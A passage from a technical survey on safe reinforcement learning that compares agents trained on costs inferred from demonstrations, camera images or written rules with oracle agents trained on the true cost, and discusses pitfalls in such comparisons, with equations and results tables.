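Measuring the gap directly would require people to label episodes from a benchmark with a built-in cost. The experimenter could then train one agent on the true cost, one on simulated labels and one on human labels, as Christiano and colleagues did for rewards. People could not label nearly 8 million single steps, so on a task like Point Goal they would have to judge long segments or whole episodes, which is where RLSF did worst.

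## Measuring the gap when costs come from demonstrations, images or text

A person can show an agent how to do a task safely, or write down what it must avoid, instead of labelling episodes. A vision-language model, which processes images and text together, can also score the agent's camera images for danger. Comparisons with an oracle are harder to interpret for these methods because many use the true cost somewhere in training, for example to produce the demonstrations.

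### How demonstrations reveal a constraint

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning infers a constraint from what an expert avoids. The learner is given the reward function, so it can identify shortcuts that would yield more reward than the expert's behaviour. If the expert never takes such a shortcut, the learner infers that it is forbidden.

The standard model assumes that the expert chooses among permitted episodes at random, with a probability proportional to the exponential of the return. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the likelihood of $N$ demonstrations as

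$$p(\mathcal{D}\mid\phi) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} \frac{e^{R(\tau_i)}\,\phi(\tau_i)}{Z_\phi}, \qquad \phi(\tau) = \prod_{t}\phi(s_t,a_t).$$

Here $R(\tau)$ is the return of episode $\tau$, $\phi(s,a)$ is a number from 0 (forbidden) to 1 (permitted), and $Z_\phi$ is the sum of $e^{R(\tau)}\phi(\tau)$ over all possible episodes.

Suppose three routes have returns of 5, 3 and −5, and the expert takes the second route all ten times. If every route were permitted, the expert would choose the second only 12% of the time, and the probability of ten such choices in a row would be below one in a billion. If the first route is forbidden, that probability rises to 99.7%. Forbidding the third route as well barely raises it further, because the expert would avoid that route anyway. The demonstrations therefore don't reveal whether the third route is dangerous, so these methods look for the smallest set of constraints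 that explains the data.

In practice, a neural network represents $\phi$, and training alternates between two updates. The first raises $\phi$ on the expert's steps and lowers it on the current policy's steps. The second trains the policy with $1-\phi$ as the cost. Training stops when the policy behaves like the expert.

Inferring constraints from demonstrations requires a competent expert. If the expert never discovered a high-reward route, the learner wrongly infers that a constraint forbids it.

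### When the oracle is also the demonstrator

Liu and colleagues built a benchmark with five simulated robots and two highway driving tasks. One robot, a two-legged runner, earns reward for the distance it covers but must not go further back than a fixed line. It moves backwards more easily than forwards, so an agent trained on reward alone tends to cross the line. The driving tasks limit a car to 40 metres per second or require it to stay 20 metres from other vehicles.

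Nobody knows the exact constraints that human drivers follow, so recordings of real drivers can't be checked against a true cost. Liu and colleagues therefore generate the demonstrations. They train PPO-Lagrangian on the true constraint, run the trained agent, and discard every episode that contains a violation. The same kind of agent is also the reference for the methods that learn from these demonstrations.

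The demonstrations are safer than the oracle because the filter removes its failures, so a learner could end up safer than the oracle. The demonstrations also come from a single policy that responds consistently to the same situation, whereas people often respond inconsistently. A weak oracle produces weak data, so the gap can be small because both the oracle and the learner perform poorly.

The learner can still improve on what it was shown and exceed the oracle's return, because it receives the task reward and explores for itself. Liu and colleagues report that some methods outperformed PPO-Lagrangian in the easier environments.

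Their own method, VICRL, learns a distribution over constraints instead of a single estimate, which makes the agent more cautious where data are scarce. In tests of 100 episodes, its violation rate was 0% with the backwards runner, 2% with a four-legged robot, 7% with a walker, 39% with a pendulum and 59% with a swimmer. On the highway, it broke the speed limit in 24% of episodes and the distance limit in 31%. A simpler method, GACL, had lower violation rates on the highway (14% and 19%) but much lower rewards. The main results table omits the oracle, which appears only in training curves, so readers can't calculate an exact gap.

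Liu and colleagues also added random actions to the expert's behaviour, so that 20%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrations contained a violation. The learners' violation rates rose with the share of bad demonstrations. Anyone who collects demonstrations without a true cost to filter them by should expect results closer to these.

### A learned constraint that people can read

A constraint learned by a neural network is hard to inspect. Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees*, instead fit boxes around the sensor readings in the expert's data and treat everything outside the boxes as forbidden. They convert the boxes into a logical formula and remove rules that the agent rarely breaks in training.

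On Point Goal, one rule in effect forbids a reading above 0.88 from a particular hazard sensor, where 1 means that the robot is inside a hazard. Other rules limit speed and acceleration, although the task is only to avoid hazards. The expert presumably never moved above the speed limit, so the method learned a rule against high speed. Someone reading the formula can spot and delete such a rule.

The expert is again PPO-Lagrangian trained on the true constraint, and Baert and colleagues report that their agents came close to its return and cost on both Goal and Push. The small gap on Push means little because the expert performed badly there, and agents with the learned constraint had returns of only 0.5 to 0.6. The Push expert's narrow range of behaviour also produced an overly strict constraint. An agent trained on Point Goal with the constraint from Point Push had a return of 0.5 at a true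 cost of 4.5, compared with 13.9 at a cost of 27.9 when the constraint was learned from Point Goal itself.

### SafeQIL and human demonstrations

In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) used human demonstrators instead of an oracle. For each of four Safety-Gymnasium tasks, they recorded 40 episodes in which a person steered the robot with a keyboard and incurred no cost.

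Their method, SafeQIL, doesn't infer an explicit constraint. It trains a classifier to estimate the probability $\phi(s)$ that a state comes from the demonstrations, and mixes the task reward $r_t$ with a penalty for unfamiliar states:

$$R_t = \phi(s_t)\,r_t + \big(1-\phi(s_t)\big)\log\phi(s_t).$$

With a task reward of 1, a state with $\phi = 0.9$ is worth 0.89 and a state with $\phi = 0.1$ is worth −1.97. SafeQIL also discourages the agent from valuing an action in an unfamiliar state above the expert's action in the most similar demonstrated state.

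The table gives the mean return and true cost over three seeds. ICRL is an earlier constraint-inference method, tested with two groups of settings. SAC-GAIL imitates the demonstrations without using the task reward, and SAC is an unconstrained agent.

| Method | Point Goal, level 1 | Point Circle, level 2 | Car Button, level 1 | Car Push, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeQIL | 5.27, cost 34.22 | 27.06, cost 29.28 | −3.81, cost 70.11 | −0.62, cost 57.20 |
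| VICRL | 21.87, cost 62.97 | 26.29, cost 5.49 | −14.12, cost 34.65 | −9.05, cost 55.80 |
| ICRL, first settings | 23.21, cost 62.60 | 28.36, cost 177.88 | 0.31, cost 222.01 | 0.00, cost 203.10 |
| ICRL, second settings | −0.50, cost 42.80 | 8.21, cost 34.07 | −15.83, cost 145.94 | 1.15, cost 178.81 |
| SAC-GAIL | 7.17, cost 44.80 | 11.89, cost 33.95 | 0.14, cost 98.15 | 0.76, cost 87.97 |
| SAC (reward only) | 27.47, cost 49.15 | 58.81, cost 392.20 | 19.49, cost 299.27 | 1.50, cost 245.36 |
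| Human demonstrator | 11.39, cost 0 | 24.28, cost 0 | 14.11, cost 0 | 7.46, cost 0 |

VICRL's result on Point Circle is the only one of the 20 from demonstration-based methods that would be feasible under the usual budget of 25. The danger there is a fixed boundary, like the lines in the benchmark that introduced VICRL. On Point Goal, where the hazards change position every episode, VICRL had a higher cost than the agent that ignored safety. SafeQIL had a lower cost than SAC on all four tasks, but its return was 81% lower than SAC's on Point Goal and negative on the last two tasks.

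The experiment has no constrained agent trained on the true cost, so it doesn't measure how much of this loss comes from having to infer what is unsafe. On Point Goal, SafeQIL earned 5.27, while the PPO-Lagrangian oracle of Chirra and colleagues, in a separate experiment, earned 26.16 at almost the same cost (34.19). The comparison is rough because the oracle's result is from its best seed and the experiments differ in other ways, but a gap this large suggests that safety itself accounts for little of SafeQIL's loss on this task.

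On Car Button, by contrast, the tuned PID-Lagrangian agent of Sootla and colleagues, which trained on the true cost, had a return of only 1.09 at a cost of 24.98, so an oracle might have done little better than the methods in the table. The human earned a return of 14.11 at zero cost, so the task allows much higher returns than current constrained agents achieve, although a person watching the screen may have had better information than the robot's sensors provide.

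Papadopoulos and Vouros did use the true cost to tune the settings of SafeQIL and its competitors for a better balance of return and cost. Someone without a cost function could not tune them this way.

They also found that more demonstrations generally made the methods worse. As the dataset grew to eight times its original size, SafeQIL's results on Point Goal became less reliable, and its mean cost plus one standard deviation rose slightly above that of unconstrained SAC. They suspect the human demonstrator's strategy changed between recording sessions, so the data paired similar situations with conflicting actions. Demonstrations from a fixed oracle policy would not drift this way, which is another reason not to assume that results on them carry over to human data.

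### Scoring safety from camera images

ShieldVLA, from Tayal and Nambi, trains robots that act on camera images and written instructions. During training, a vision-language model scores each image from 0 to 1 on five questions, such as how close the nearest obstacle is and whether the robot is heading towards it. The severity $\rho$ is a weighted sum of these scores.

These raw scores have no fixed meaning, so Tayal and Nambi calibrate them with one label per episode that records whether anything unsafe happened. They fit two constants, $a$ and $b$, and define the safety margin of an image $o$ as $\ell(o) = -(a\rho(o)+b)$, which should be positive when the robot is safe and negative when it isn't.

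A safety critic then learns to look ahead. For an action $a$ that leads from image $o$ to image $o'$, its training target is

$$Q(o,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(o) + \gamma\min\big\{\ell(o),\; \max_{a'}Q(o',a')\big\}.$$

When $\gamma$ is close to 1, the safety value is roughly the lowest margin the robot will experience if it behaves as safely as possible after the action. If the best available path has margins of 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1, the value at the start is about −0.1, so the critic detects the danger two steps early. The policy trains only on the task reward where the value is above a threshold, and only to raise the safety value elsewhere.

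Dubins-VL is the car task from the earlier comparison of success rates. Its oracle trains the same kind of critic on the true distance to the nearest obstacle minus a required clearance. The table also lists the cost, the number of unsafe steps per episode.

| Method on Dubins-VL | Success rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained agent | 0.08 | 45.7 |
| SafeVLA (Lagrangian) | 0.22 | 2.66 |
| ShieldVLA | 0.32 | 1.30 |
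| Oracle with true distance | 0.38 | 1.13 |

ShieldVLA's cost was 0.17 higher than the oracle's, but its standard deviation over three seeds was 0.43, so the experiment can't establish that this gap is real. The gap in success rate is also uncertain, both because of the number of evaluation episodes and because ShieldVLA's success rate had a standard deviation of 0.05 between seeds. Tayal and Nambi write that ShieldVLA matched the oracle with zero cost, but their table contradicts this.

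The threshold also affects the result more than the source of the margin does. When Tayal and Nambi varied the threshold, ShieldVLA beat the oracle on both measures at 0.05, with a success rate of 0.46 and a cost of 0.82. They report the oracle at only one setting, so its result is not an upper bound for ShieldVLA.

### Why one oracle doesn't cover five benchmarks

ShieldVLA has an oracle only on Dubins-VL, the simplest of its five benchmarks. The car moves at a constant speed and the policy controls only its steering. The obstacles are round, and the camera shows the whole scene from directly above. The policy is a small custom network, not one of the large pretrained models used elsewhere.

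The other benchmarks involve an indoor robot with a forward-facing camera, two household tasks and a robot arm. Obstacles can be out of view, and household dangers include blind spots and fragile objects, which distance to the nearest obstacle doesn't capture. The vision-language model may make far more mistakes on such images. In a test on difficult images from the indoor robot, taken before any contact, the model's best version gave the more dangerous of two images the worse score only 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The small gap on Dubins-VL may therefore not hold on the other tasks.

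ShieldVLA beat SafeVLA on all four. With the indoor robot, for example, ShieldVLA had a success rate of 0.54 at a cost of 6.90, compared with 0.34 at 14.6 for SafeVLA. This shows an improvement over another method, but not how much better the same critic would do with a perfect margin.

The closest substitute is an experiment in which Tayal and Nambi replaced the image scores with a plain collision signal:

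| Benchmark | Image scores: success, cost | Collision signal: success, cost |
|---|---|---|
| Indoor robot | 0.54, cost 6.90 | 0.31, cost 2.80 |
| Household navigation | 0.68, cost 1.44 | 0.65, cost 1.60 |
| Household fetching | 0.49, cost 5.50 | 0.60, cost 7.14 |
| Robot arm | 0.45, cost 3.50 | 0.25, cost 1.20 |

The collision signal made the agent safer but less successful on two tasks and had the opposite effect on fetching. It gives no warning before contact, so it is a much weaker reference than the true distance. An oracle for these tasks would need an exact, graded measure of each danger.

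*SafeDojo* (2026) relies more on the simulator. Its safety model learns to predict contact from labelled collisions, using 750 episodes with a collision and 750 without for each group of tasks. A robot-arm policy then trains inside a learned video simulation, where the safety model supplies the cost. On the benchmark's first level, the policy completed 53.25% of tasks without a collision, compared with 45.00% for SafeVLA. On a second level, with obstacles in new places, the two were almost equal at 49.62% and 49.50%. *SafeDojo* reports no version trained directly on true collisions, so the effect of the safety model's errors is unknown.

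### Constraints written in words

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2020) introduced HazardWorld, in which each episode comes with a written rule. Paid online workers wrote more than 3,000 of these rules. Some limit how often the agent may enter a kind of terrain, some set a minimum distance, and some depend on earlier events, such as "Make sure you don't walk on water after walking on grass".

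Their agent, POLCO, first trains an interpreter. A random policy explores, and the simulator's true cost shows which squares in view the rule forbids. The interpreter learns to predict a map of these squares from the text and the agent's view. It also learns to predict how many violations the rule allows, with the true number as its target. The policy then trains on the predicted costs alone. In the final test, the agent gets unfamiliar sentences and a new reward function, but no cost signal.

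POLCO earned up to 11 times as much reward as the baselines and reduced violations by a factor of up to 1.8. The baselines were a random agent, an agent that ignored the rules, and one that processed the text and the view together without a separate interpreter. None of them was the same policy trained with the true map. Yang and colleagues used the true map and limit in a later experiment, but only to test which parts of the policy network mattered. Comparing that version with the ordinary one would have measured how much of the error came from the interpreter.

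Later work provides comparisons with agents trained on the true cost. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024), the constrained baselines receive the true cost, while the proposed method uses a predicted cost. According to the paper, the predicted cost can count risky but permitted actions as violations, which makes the policy more cautious. The baselines also process the rules differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the predicted cost.

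In *From Text to Trajectory*, Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2024) made a closer comparison by training PPO-Lagrangian and two other constrained algorithms once on the true cost and once on a cost predicted from text. Their model, TTCT, learns from episodes paired with a written rule that each one breaks. It places episodes and rules in a common space, where an episode should lie close to the rules it violates. If the similarity passes a threshold, TTCT assigns the step a cost of 1. Before that point, a second component assigns smaller costs to steps that lead towards a violation.

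Every algorithm had a lower violation rate with the predicted cost than with the true cost on both tasks, by a factor of up to 4, and earned similar rewards. The true cost was at a disadvantage because the agent received it only on breaking the rule, which also ended the episode. Under the rule "Don't touch lava after you touch grass", for example, stepping on grass has no true cost, although it makes every later contact with lava a violation. When Dong and colleagues removed the component that assigns these early costs, the agents performed about as well as those trained on the true cost. This suggests that TTCT detects violations accurately and that its advantage comes from the early costs. An oracle that also assigned the true cost to earlier steps would be a stronger reference.

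### Where the true cost enters training

A method can avoid training its policy on the true cost and still depend on it elsewhere.

| Source | Use of the true cost before final evaluation | Comparison with a true-cost agent |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Trains the expert and filters its episodes | Yes, with the agent that produced the data |
| Baert and colleagues | Trains the expert | Yes, with the agent that produced the data |
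| Papadopoulos and Vouros | Guides the choice of settings | No |
| Tayal and Nambi | One safety label per episode | On one of five benchmarks |
| *SafeDojo* | Collision labels as a training target | No |
| Yang and colleagues | Forbidden squares and limits as training targets | No direct comparison |
| Dong and colleagues | Pairs of episodes and the rules they break | Yes, with the same algorithms |

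A method that uses more of the true cost is closer to the oracle by construction. If a model learns to reproduce the simulator's cost at every step, then with enough data its predictions match the true cost, and an agent trained on them becomes the oracle. The informative test for such a model is whether it still works on new images or sentences. A learner trained on demonstrations from an oracle also gets information about the true cost from the expert's behaviour, even though it never receives a cost value.

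In an application without a cost function, people could still record demonstrations for SafeQIL or label whole episodes for ShieldVLA, but they could not train the experts that Liu and colleagues used or generate POLCO's target maps automatically. To estimate the gap for such an application, an experimenter should use the true cost only to train the oracle and score the final policies, not to collect data or tune.

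## Checking a result that matches or beats the oracle

Several agents in the earlier comparisons matched or beat an oracle. Under the conditions already set out, no feasible policy can beat a perfect oracle, so a result like this needs an explanation. The tested method may have made training easier, the oracle may have trained badly, or the comparison may be unfair.

VLM-Safe-RL is a useful test case because its developers, Tetteh and Fleming, report many of the ways its results could mislead. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), they start with PPO-Lagrangian trained on the true cost, which is the usual oracle, and add scores from CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a sentence. CLIP scores images against four sentences that describe safe driving and four that describe danger, such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier".

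The reward bonus is the match with the safe sentences multiplied by a confidence weight, which grows with the difference between the matches with the safe and danger sentences. The Lagrange multiplier's update also uses the average match with the danger sentences. The policy acts on the same sensor readings as the oracle's policy and never receives the images, so the match scores can improve training but can't raise the best achievable return.

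### Did the agent do the task?

In Safety-Gymnasium's FormulaOne task, a car has to reach seven goals in order around a walled track. The hardest level has 200 barriers. Tetteh and Fleming tested 20 trained runs across six methods for 50 episodes each, and the car completed none of the seven stages in any of the 1,000 episodes.

The table gives each method's averages, excluding one run that had saved only its untrained starting policy. Net progress is how much closer the car got to its current goal, in the simulator's distance units.

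| Method | Distance travelled | Net progress | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (reward only) | 5.69 | 2.29 | 342.0 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 3.47 | 1.05 | 85.8 |
| CPO | 2.23 | 0.53 | 38.9 |
| VLM-Safe-RL without confidence weight | 2.14 | 0.55 | 22.6 |
| VLM-Safe-RL without confidence weight or multiplier term | 1.91 | 0.57 | 21.6 |
| Full VLM-Safe-RL | 2.31 | 0.40 | 15.7 |

VLM-Safe-RL has the lowest cost, well within the budget of 25. But across the six methods, cost correlates with distance travelled (0.978) and net progress (0.991), and a car that hardly moves along the track hits few barriers.

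This correlation is based on only six averages, and PPO and PPO-Lagrangian produce most of it. The other four methods travelled similar distances, but their costs differed by a factor of 2.5. Across individual episodes, the correlation between cost and distance was only 0.38. Distance alone therefore doesn't explain VLM-Safe-RL's low cost, but the method also made the least progress. Its cost per unit of net progress was about 40, compared with 41 and 38 for the two reduced versions, so by this measure the full method was no safer than they were.

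An experimenter can catch this problem by reporting task completion alongside return and cost. If no method completes the task, the measured costs can't show which method would complete it most safely.

### Is the reference matched?

Tetteh and Fleming had two sets of PPO-Lagrangian runs without images. The matched set used the same training settings as VLM-Safe-RL. The unmatched set made 10 update passes per batch instead of 40 and started the multiplier at 0 instead of 0.001. The table gives the results on the first 20 evaluation episodes of each run, including the catastrophe rate, which is the share of episodes with a cost above 100.

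| Method | Runs | Episodes | Catastrophe rate | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLM-Safe-RL | 5 | 100 | 8.0% | 18.0% |
| PPO-Lagrangian, unmatched | 3 | 60 | 18.3% | 26.7% |
| PPO-Lagrangian, matched | 2 | 40 | 2.5% | 17.5% |

VLM-Safe-RL appears to cut catastrophes by more than half compared with the unmatched baseline, but to triple them compared with the matched one. Over 50 episodes per run, the average cost was 22.1 for VLM-Safe-RL, 108.6 for the unmatched baseline and 10.7 for the matched one. The two baselines are the same algorithm trained on the same cost, so the tenfold difference in their average costs must come from settings and seeds.

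The matched comparison doesn't prove that the image scores did harm. Its catastrophe rate of 2.5% is one episode out of 40. With five runs of one method and two of the other, the seven runs can be divided in only 21 ways, so even a perfect separation could happen by chance almost 5% of the time. Tetteh and Fleming call the comparison uninformative about safety, which is fair, especially since no policy could complete the course.

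A file error can also distort a reference. The excluded untrained policy had an average cost of 307.9. Including it would have raised its method's average from 21.6 to 117.1 and made every competitor look better by comparison. Checking each run separately before averaging would reveal such an outlier.

### Does the return include a bonus?

Training software usually logs the reward that the learner receives. If a method adds a bonus to that reward, the logged return includes the bonus and is not comparable with the oracle's.

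Tetteh and Fleming added CLIP bonuses to two versions of CPO. One version normalises the safe and danger scores together, and the other keeps them separate.

| CPO version | Logged return | Bonus | Return without the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores normalised together | 21.62 | 21.28 | 0.34 |
| Scores kept separate | 63.88 | 63.63 | 0.24 |

The second version appears to earn three times as much as the first, but the difference in logged returns comes from a bonus in the scoring formula. Without the bonus, the two differ by less than 0.1, and the first is slightly ahead. The bonus at each step is 0.1 times a score between 0 and 1, so over 1,000 steps an average score of 0.636 adds 63.6 to the return, whether or not the car makes progress.

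VLM-Safe-RL had a logged return of 31.8 over its last ten training epochs, but only 0.06 when evaluated without the bonus. The environment gives a reward of 10 for reaching a single goal, so a return of 0.06 is negligible.

The same problem affects any method that trains on a modified reward. A fixed penalty, for example, lowers the logged return instead of raising it. The safest solution is to run the final policy in the original environment and add up only the original rewards and true costs.

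### Does the effect survive other seeds and settings?

VLM-Safe-RL's best result comes from MetaDrive, a driving simulator whose Easy, Medium and Hard levels have progressively denser traffic and larger maps. The table compares VLM-Safe-RL's catastrophe rates with PPO-Lagrangian's. It also shows how much the rate changed when Tetteh and Fleming retrained VLM-Safe-RL with the same settings.

| Setting | Seeds per method | PPO-Lagrangian | VLM-Safe-RL | 95% interval for the difference, in points | Spread between replications, in points |
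|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3 | 14.0% | 32.7% | +5.3 to +35.3 | 7.5 |
| Medium | 5 | 26.0% | 28.0% | −8.8 to +14.0 | 6.8 |
| Hard | 10 | 31.6% | 19.4% | −21.8 to −3.2 | 8.2 |

On Hard, the catastrophe rate fell by 12.2 points, with an interval that excludes zero, and nine of the ten seeds improved. The rate more than doubled on Easy and hardly changed on Medium. It stayed about the same, at 13.2% and 12.7%, on a separate task in another simulator, Bullet Safety-Gym. A paper that reported only Hard would make the result look like a clear success.

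The improvement on Hard is probably real, but the replications show that its size, measured at 12.2 points, is very uncertain. On the four seeds that both sets of Hard runs shared, the catastrophe rates differed by 11.5 points, although the method hadn't changed.

The harm on Easy is also uncertain. Its interval excludes zero but was computed by resampling only three runs per method. With so few runs, an exact test can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.1, however large the difference.

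Changing the wording of the sentences didn't reverse either result. Across three sets of sentences, the catastrophe rate ranged from 19.4% to 22.2% on Hard and from 23.3% to 32.7% on Easy. The results changed more with the evaluation procedure. In an earlier evaluation with random traffic and fewer episodes, the catastrophe rate fell from 41.0% to 26.0% on Medium but only from 28.3% to 26.7% on Hard. The final evaluation fixed the traffic and restarted the simulator for every episode, and the improvement appeared on Hard instead of Medium. The two evaluations also used different trained policies, so the procedure may not be the only cause.

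The evaluation scenarios also came from the training pool. The software divides each scenario number by the size of the pool and uses the remainder, so scenario 10,000 in a pool of 10,000 becomes scenario 0. The results therefore don't test whether the policies generalise to new scenarios.

Inactivity may explain part of the improvement on Hard. For VLM-Safe-RL, 28.6% of episodes had no safety cost and a return below 20, compared with 5.2% for PPO-Lagrangian. The average return still improved, from −653 to −468, so the policies weren't just inactive.

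### Does the signal carry the claimed information?

Even a reliable improvement doesn't show that CLIP recognises danger. In a follow-up, *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) audited the confidence weight separately from the training that uses it. They recorded 180 FormulaOne episodes from three policies trained without images, then scored the frames. The policies never received the scores, so the scores couldn't influence when the car crashed.

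The recordings contained 130 contacts that followed at least 20 steps without contact. The confidence weight began to fall about 20 steps before each one. It might have fallen only because the weight is lower near barriers, so the audit matched each moment before a contact with contact-free moments with the hazards in similar positions. The fall was 0.160 before matching and 0.131 to 0.153 after it, depending on which measurements had to match. The weight therefore contains some information about upcoming contacts that the positions of the hazards don't explain.

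The earlier VLM-Safe-RL study found no CLIP score that rose before a contact and concluded that the scores gave no warning. Its data are compatible with the audit's, because a fall in a safety score can also be a warning if the hazard causes the fall.

Further tests suggest that the CLIP margin, the safe match minus the danger match, doesn't detect hazards. Before contact, the margin fell by 1.37 standard deviations when the nearest hazard was far away, but by only 0.34 when it was close, with an interval that included zero. A hazard detector should show the opposite pattern, although the audit didn't formally test the difference between the two results.

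Negating all four safe sentences barely changed the fall in the score, from 0.53 to 0.51, but using sentences about unrelated scenes turned the fall into a rise of 0.44. All eight original sentences describe a car, most of them on a track, so Tetteh and Fleming conclude that the score drops when the view stops resembling that scene. This may happen when a car turns off course, before it is close to any barrier.

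The effect also depends on the camera. In FormulaOne, the audit could establish a fall only in the view from the car. In the top-down images that MetaDrive uses, it found no fall at any of 51 time steps around 416 contacts, so an early warning probably didn't cause the improvement on Hard. These conclusions apply to one version of CLIP. With a larger version, the danger score did rise before contact, but the audit didn't test why.

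#### The constant-signal control

The audit also trained new agents on MetaDrive Hard, with 10 or 15 seeds per method and 200 evaluation episodes per seed. One control fixed the confidence weight at its average of 0.85. Another replayed the weights from a different episode, so they still changed smoothly over time but no longer depended on the current image.

| Confidence weight | Catastrophe rate |
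|---|---|
| No CLIP bonus | 28.1% |
| From the current image | 19.2% |
| Constant 0.85 | 17.6% |
| Replayed from another episode | 21.0% |

The constant weight did about as well as the real one, with a difference of 1.6 points (p = 0.71), and it improved on no bonus (p = 0.036). The improvement therefore doesn't require a confidence weight that responds to the image. The two weights may still not be equal, because the experiment was too small to detect modest differences.

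In VLM-Safe-RL, the confidence weight multiplies another image score, so a stricter control would hold the whole bonus constant. Shuffling learned costs between episodes is the same kind of test. If an agent does equally well with the shuffled costs, its success doesn't come from information about which steps are dangerous.

#### How an averaged signal can shift the budget

VLM-Safe-RL also uses the images to adjust the multiplier. Instead of responding only to the excess cost, the multiplier responds to

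$$(\hat{J}_c - d) + \eta_2(\bar{u} - \tau),$$

where $\bar{u}$ is the average danger score, $\tau$ is a reference level and $\eta_2$ is a weight. If the multiplier settles at a positive value, this expression is zero, so

$$J_c = d + \eta_2(\tau - \bar{u}).$$

With $d = 25$, $\eta_2 = 0.01$, $\tau = 0.5$ and the measured average of 0.624, the cost settles at 24.999, so the image scores tighten the budget by about 0.001. When Tetteh and Fleming replayed the training logs without this term, the multiplier never changed by more than 0.00036.

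A larger weight could have a visible effect without adding useful information. Suppose a method adds $b$ times a signal to the true cost, and for every policy the signal's expected total is $\alpha J_c + \beta$. The constraint on the combined cost is then equivalent to

$$J_c + b(\alpha J_c + \beta) \le d \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad J_c \le \frac{d - b\beta}{1 + b\alpha},$$

as long as $1 + b\alpha$ is positive. With $d = 25$, $b = 1$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 5$, the method has an effective budget of 13.3. It would have fewer violations than an oracle with a budget of 25, but an oracle with a budget of 13.3 would have to meet exactly the same constraint.

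The relation between signal and cost has to hold for every policy, and the audit didn't test whether it does for CLIP scores. But averaging always discards a signal's timing, so even a perfect crash predictor, once averaged over a training epoch of 20,000 steps, can't be used to identify which moment was dangerous. Training the oracle at several budgets would expose such a shift.

### Is the oracle weak?

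An oracle can fail because its algorithm predicts future costs poorly, because the true cost gives it too little to learn from, or because it learns a bad policy despite good information.

#### Errors in predicted cost

*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) compared seven safe algorithms on a benchmark with eight types of robot, including drones, arms and walkers. All seven had access to the true cost and a target of zero. CPO, its variant PCPO and the Lagrangian methods reduced costs but struggled to eliminate violations. An oracle with a zero budget is therefore likely to be infeasible, as PPO-Lagrangian was on Blocked Swimmer. A learned cost can be safer than such an oracle without being especially good.

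One reason is that these algorithms rely on learned predictions of later costs, usually from a network called a critic, and their updates are only as good as those predictions. Small prediction errors may not matter when the budget is 25, but they do when it is zero.

GUARD's clearest evidence comes from Safety Layer, which predicts the next cost with a linear model and changes any action predicted to be unsafe. It kept costs low for a drone and a three-joint arm. On Ant, a four-legged robot whose movement can depend on small changes in action in complicated ways, the linear predictions became inaccurate and costs rose sharply, even though the algorithm had the true cost throughout. The comparison doesn't show how much prediction errors contributed to violations by CPO and the Lagrangian methods.

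#### A cost that comes too late

*AutoCost* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2023) traces the same failure to sparse costs. On Safety Gym's Goal task, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian brought the average cost down to 0.5 when the budget was 0.5, but neither reached zero when the budget was zero. The true cost stays at zero until the robot enters a hazard, so the agent gets no warning. As violations become rare, the agent has fewer examples to learn from.

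Setting a stricter budget didn't solve the problem. With a budget of −1, which no policy can meet, CPO eliminated violations but lost much of its return, and PPO-Lagrangian behaved much as it did with a budget of zero. When He and colleagues replaced the true cost with one that penalized every step towards the nearest hazard, PPO-Lagrangian came close to zero violations with a good return. The same cost hurt CPO's return, so a cost that suits one algorithm may not suit another.

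AutoCost searches for an extra cost to add to the true one:

1. It creates 50 small neural networks, each with 41 parameters, that turn the robot's readings of nearby hazards into a cost.
2. It trains CPO and PPO-Lagrangian with each network's cost added to the true cost.
3. It keeps the 10% of networks with the lowest true cost after training. If more than 10% reach zero violations, it keeps those with the highest return.
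4. It makes random changes to these networks to produce the next 50, and repeats.

He et al. ran the search on one task with the Point robot, then tested the best network on four Point tasks with five seeds and a budget of zero. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian both reached zero violations on all four tasks with the extra cost, and on none without it. Both also reached zero with the Car robot, but only PPO-Lagrangian did with Doggo, where CPO never learned the task. The extra cost lowered return.

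The evolved network assigns a cost to positions just outside a hazard, so the agent receives a warning before it enters. A hand-made cost with a wide safety margin also eliminated violations, but its return was much lower.

Agents trained on AutoCost's evolved cost alone still had some violations, but far fewer than the oracle agents, which were trained on the true cost alone. However, the search for the evolved cost used the true cost to judge every network, and it took 54 hours, compared with about 4 for an ordinary set of training runs on one task. The result is therefore evidence that the true cost is a poor training signal at a zero budget, not that an agent can do without it. A method that learns a smoother cost may beat PPO-Lagrangian for the same reason, as TTCT did with its early costs.

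#### Good information, bad policy

In offline reinforcement learning, *Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) learns a safety value for each state from comparisons of short clips. A program produces the comparisons from the true cost. The method averages the value over each episode, keeps the episodes with the highest averages, and trains a policy to imitate them.

A more common approach keeps every episode but gives more weight to steps that are safe according to a learned value. To test this, Haroon and Fleming replaced the learned value with one trained on the full true cost. The resulting oracle went well over the budget of 25 on three navigation tasks. The table compares this oracle with their own method and with an agent that uses a true label for every episode to imitate only those within the budget.

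| Task | Weighted steps, full true cost | Safe episodes only, true labels | Certified Safety Curation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal2 | 9.70, cost 39.5 | 3.71, cost 16.4 | 3.65, cost 19.4 |
| PointGoal1 | 19.08, cost 31.5 | 10.44, cost 12.6 | 7.19, cost 8.7 |
| PointGoal2 | 12.15, cost 49.6 | 7.09, cost 21.4 | 6.17, cost 20.8 |

The first entry in each cell is the return. The agents in the first two columns both use the true cost, but only the one that imitates whole episodes stays within the budget, so missing safety information can't explain the first column's failures. The weighted oracle met the budget on five of the six other tasks in this analysis, so whether it stays within budget depends on the task.

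Haroon and Fleming explain the failure with an example. Suppose an episode has 1,000 steps, the agent chooses between a safe and an unsafe action at each step, and the budget is zero. One recorded episode in five is entirely safe. In the others, each action is safe with a probability of 0.7, so 76% of all recorded actions are safe.

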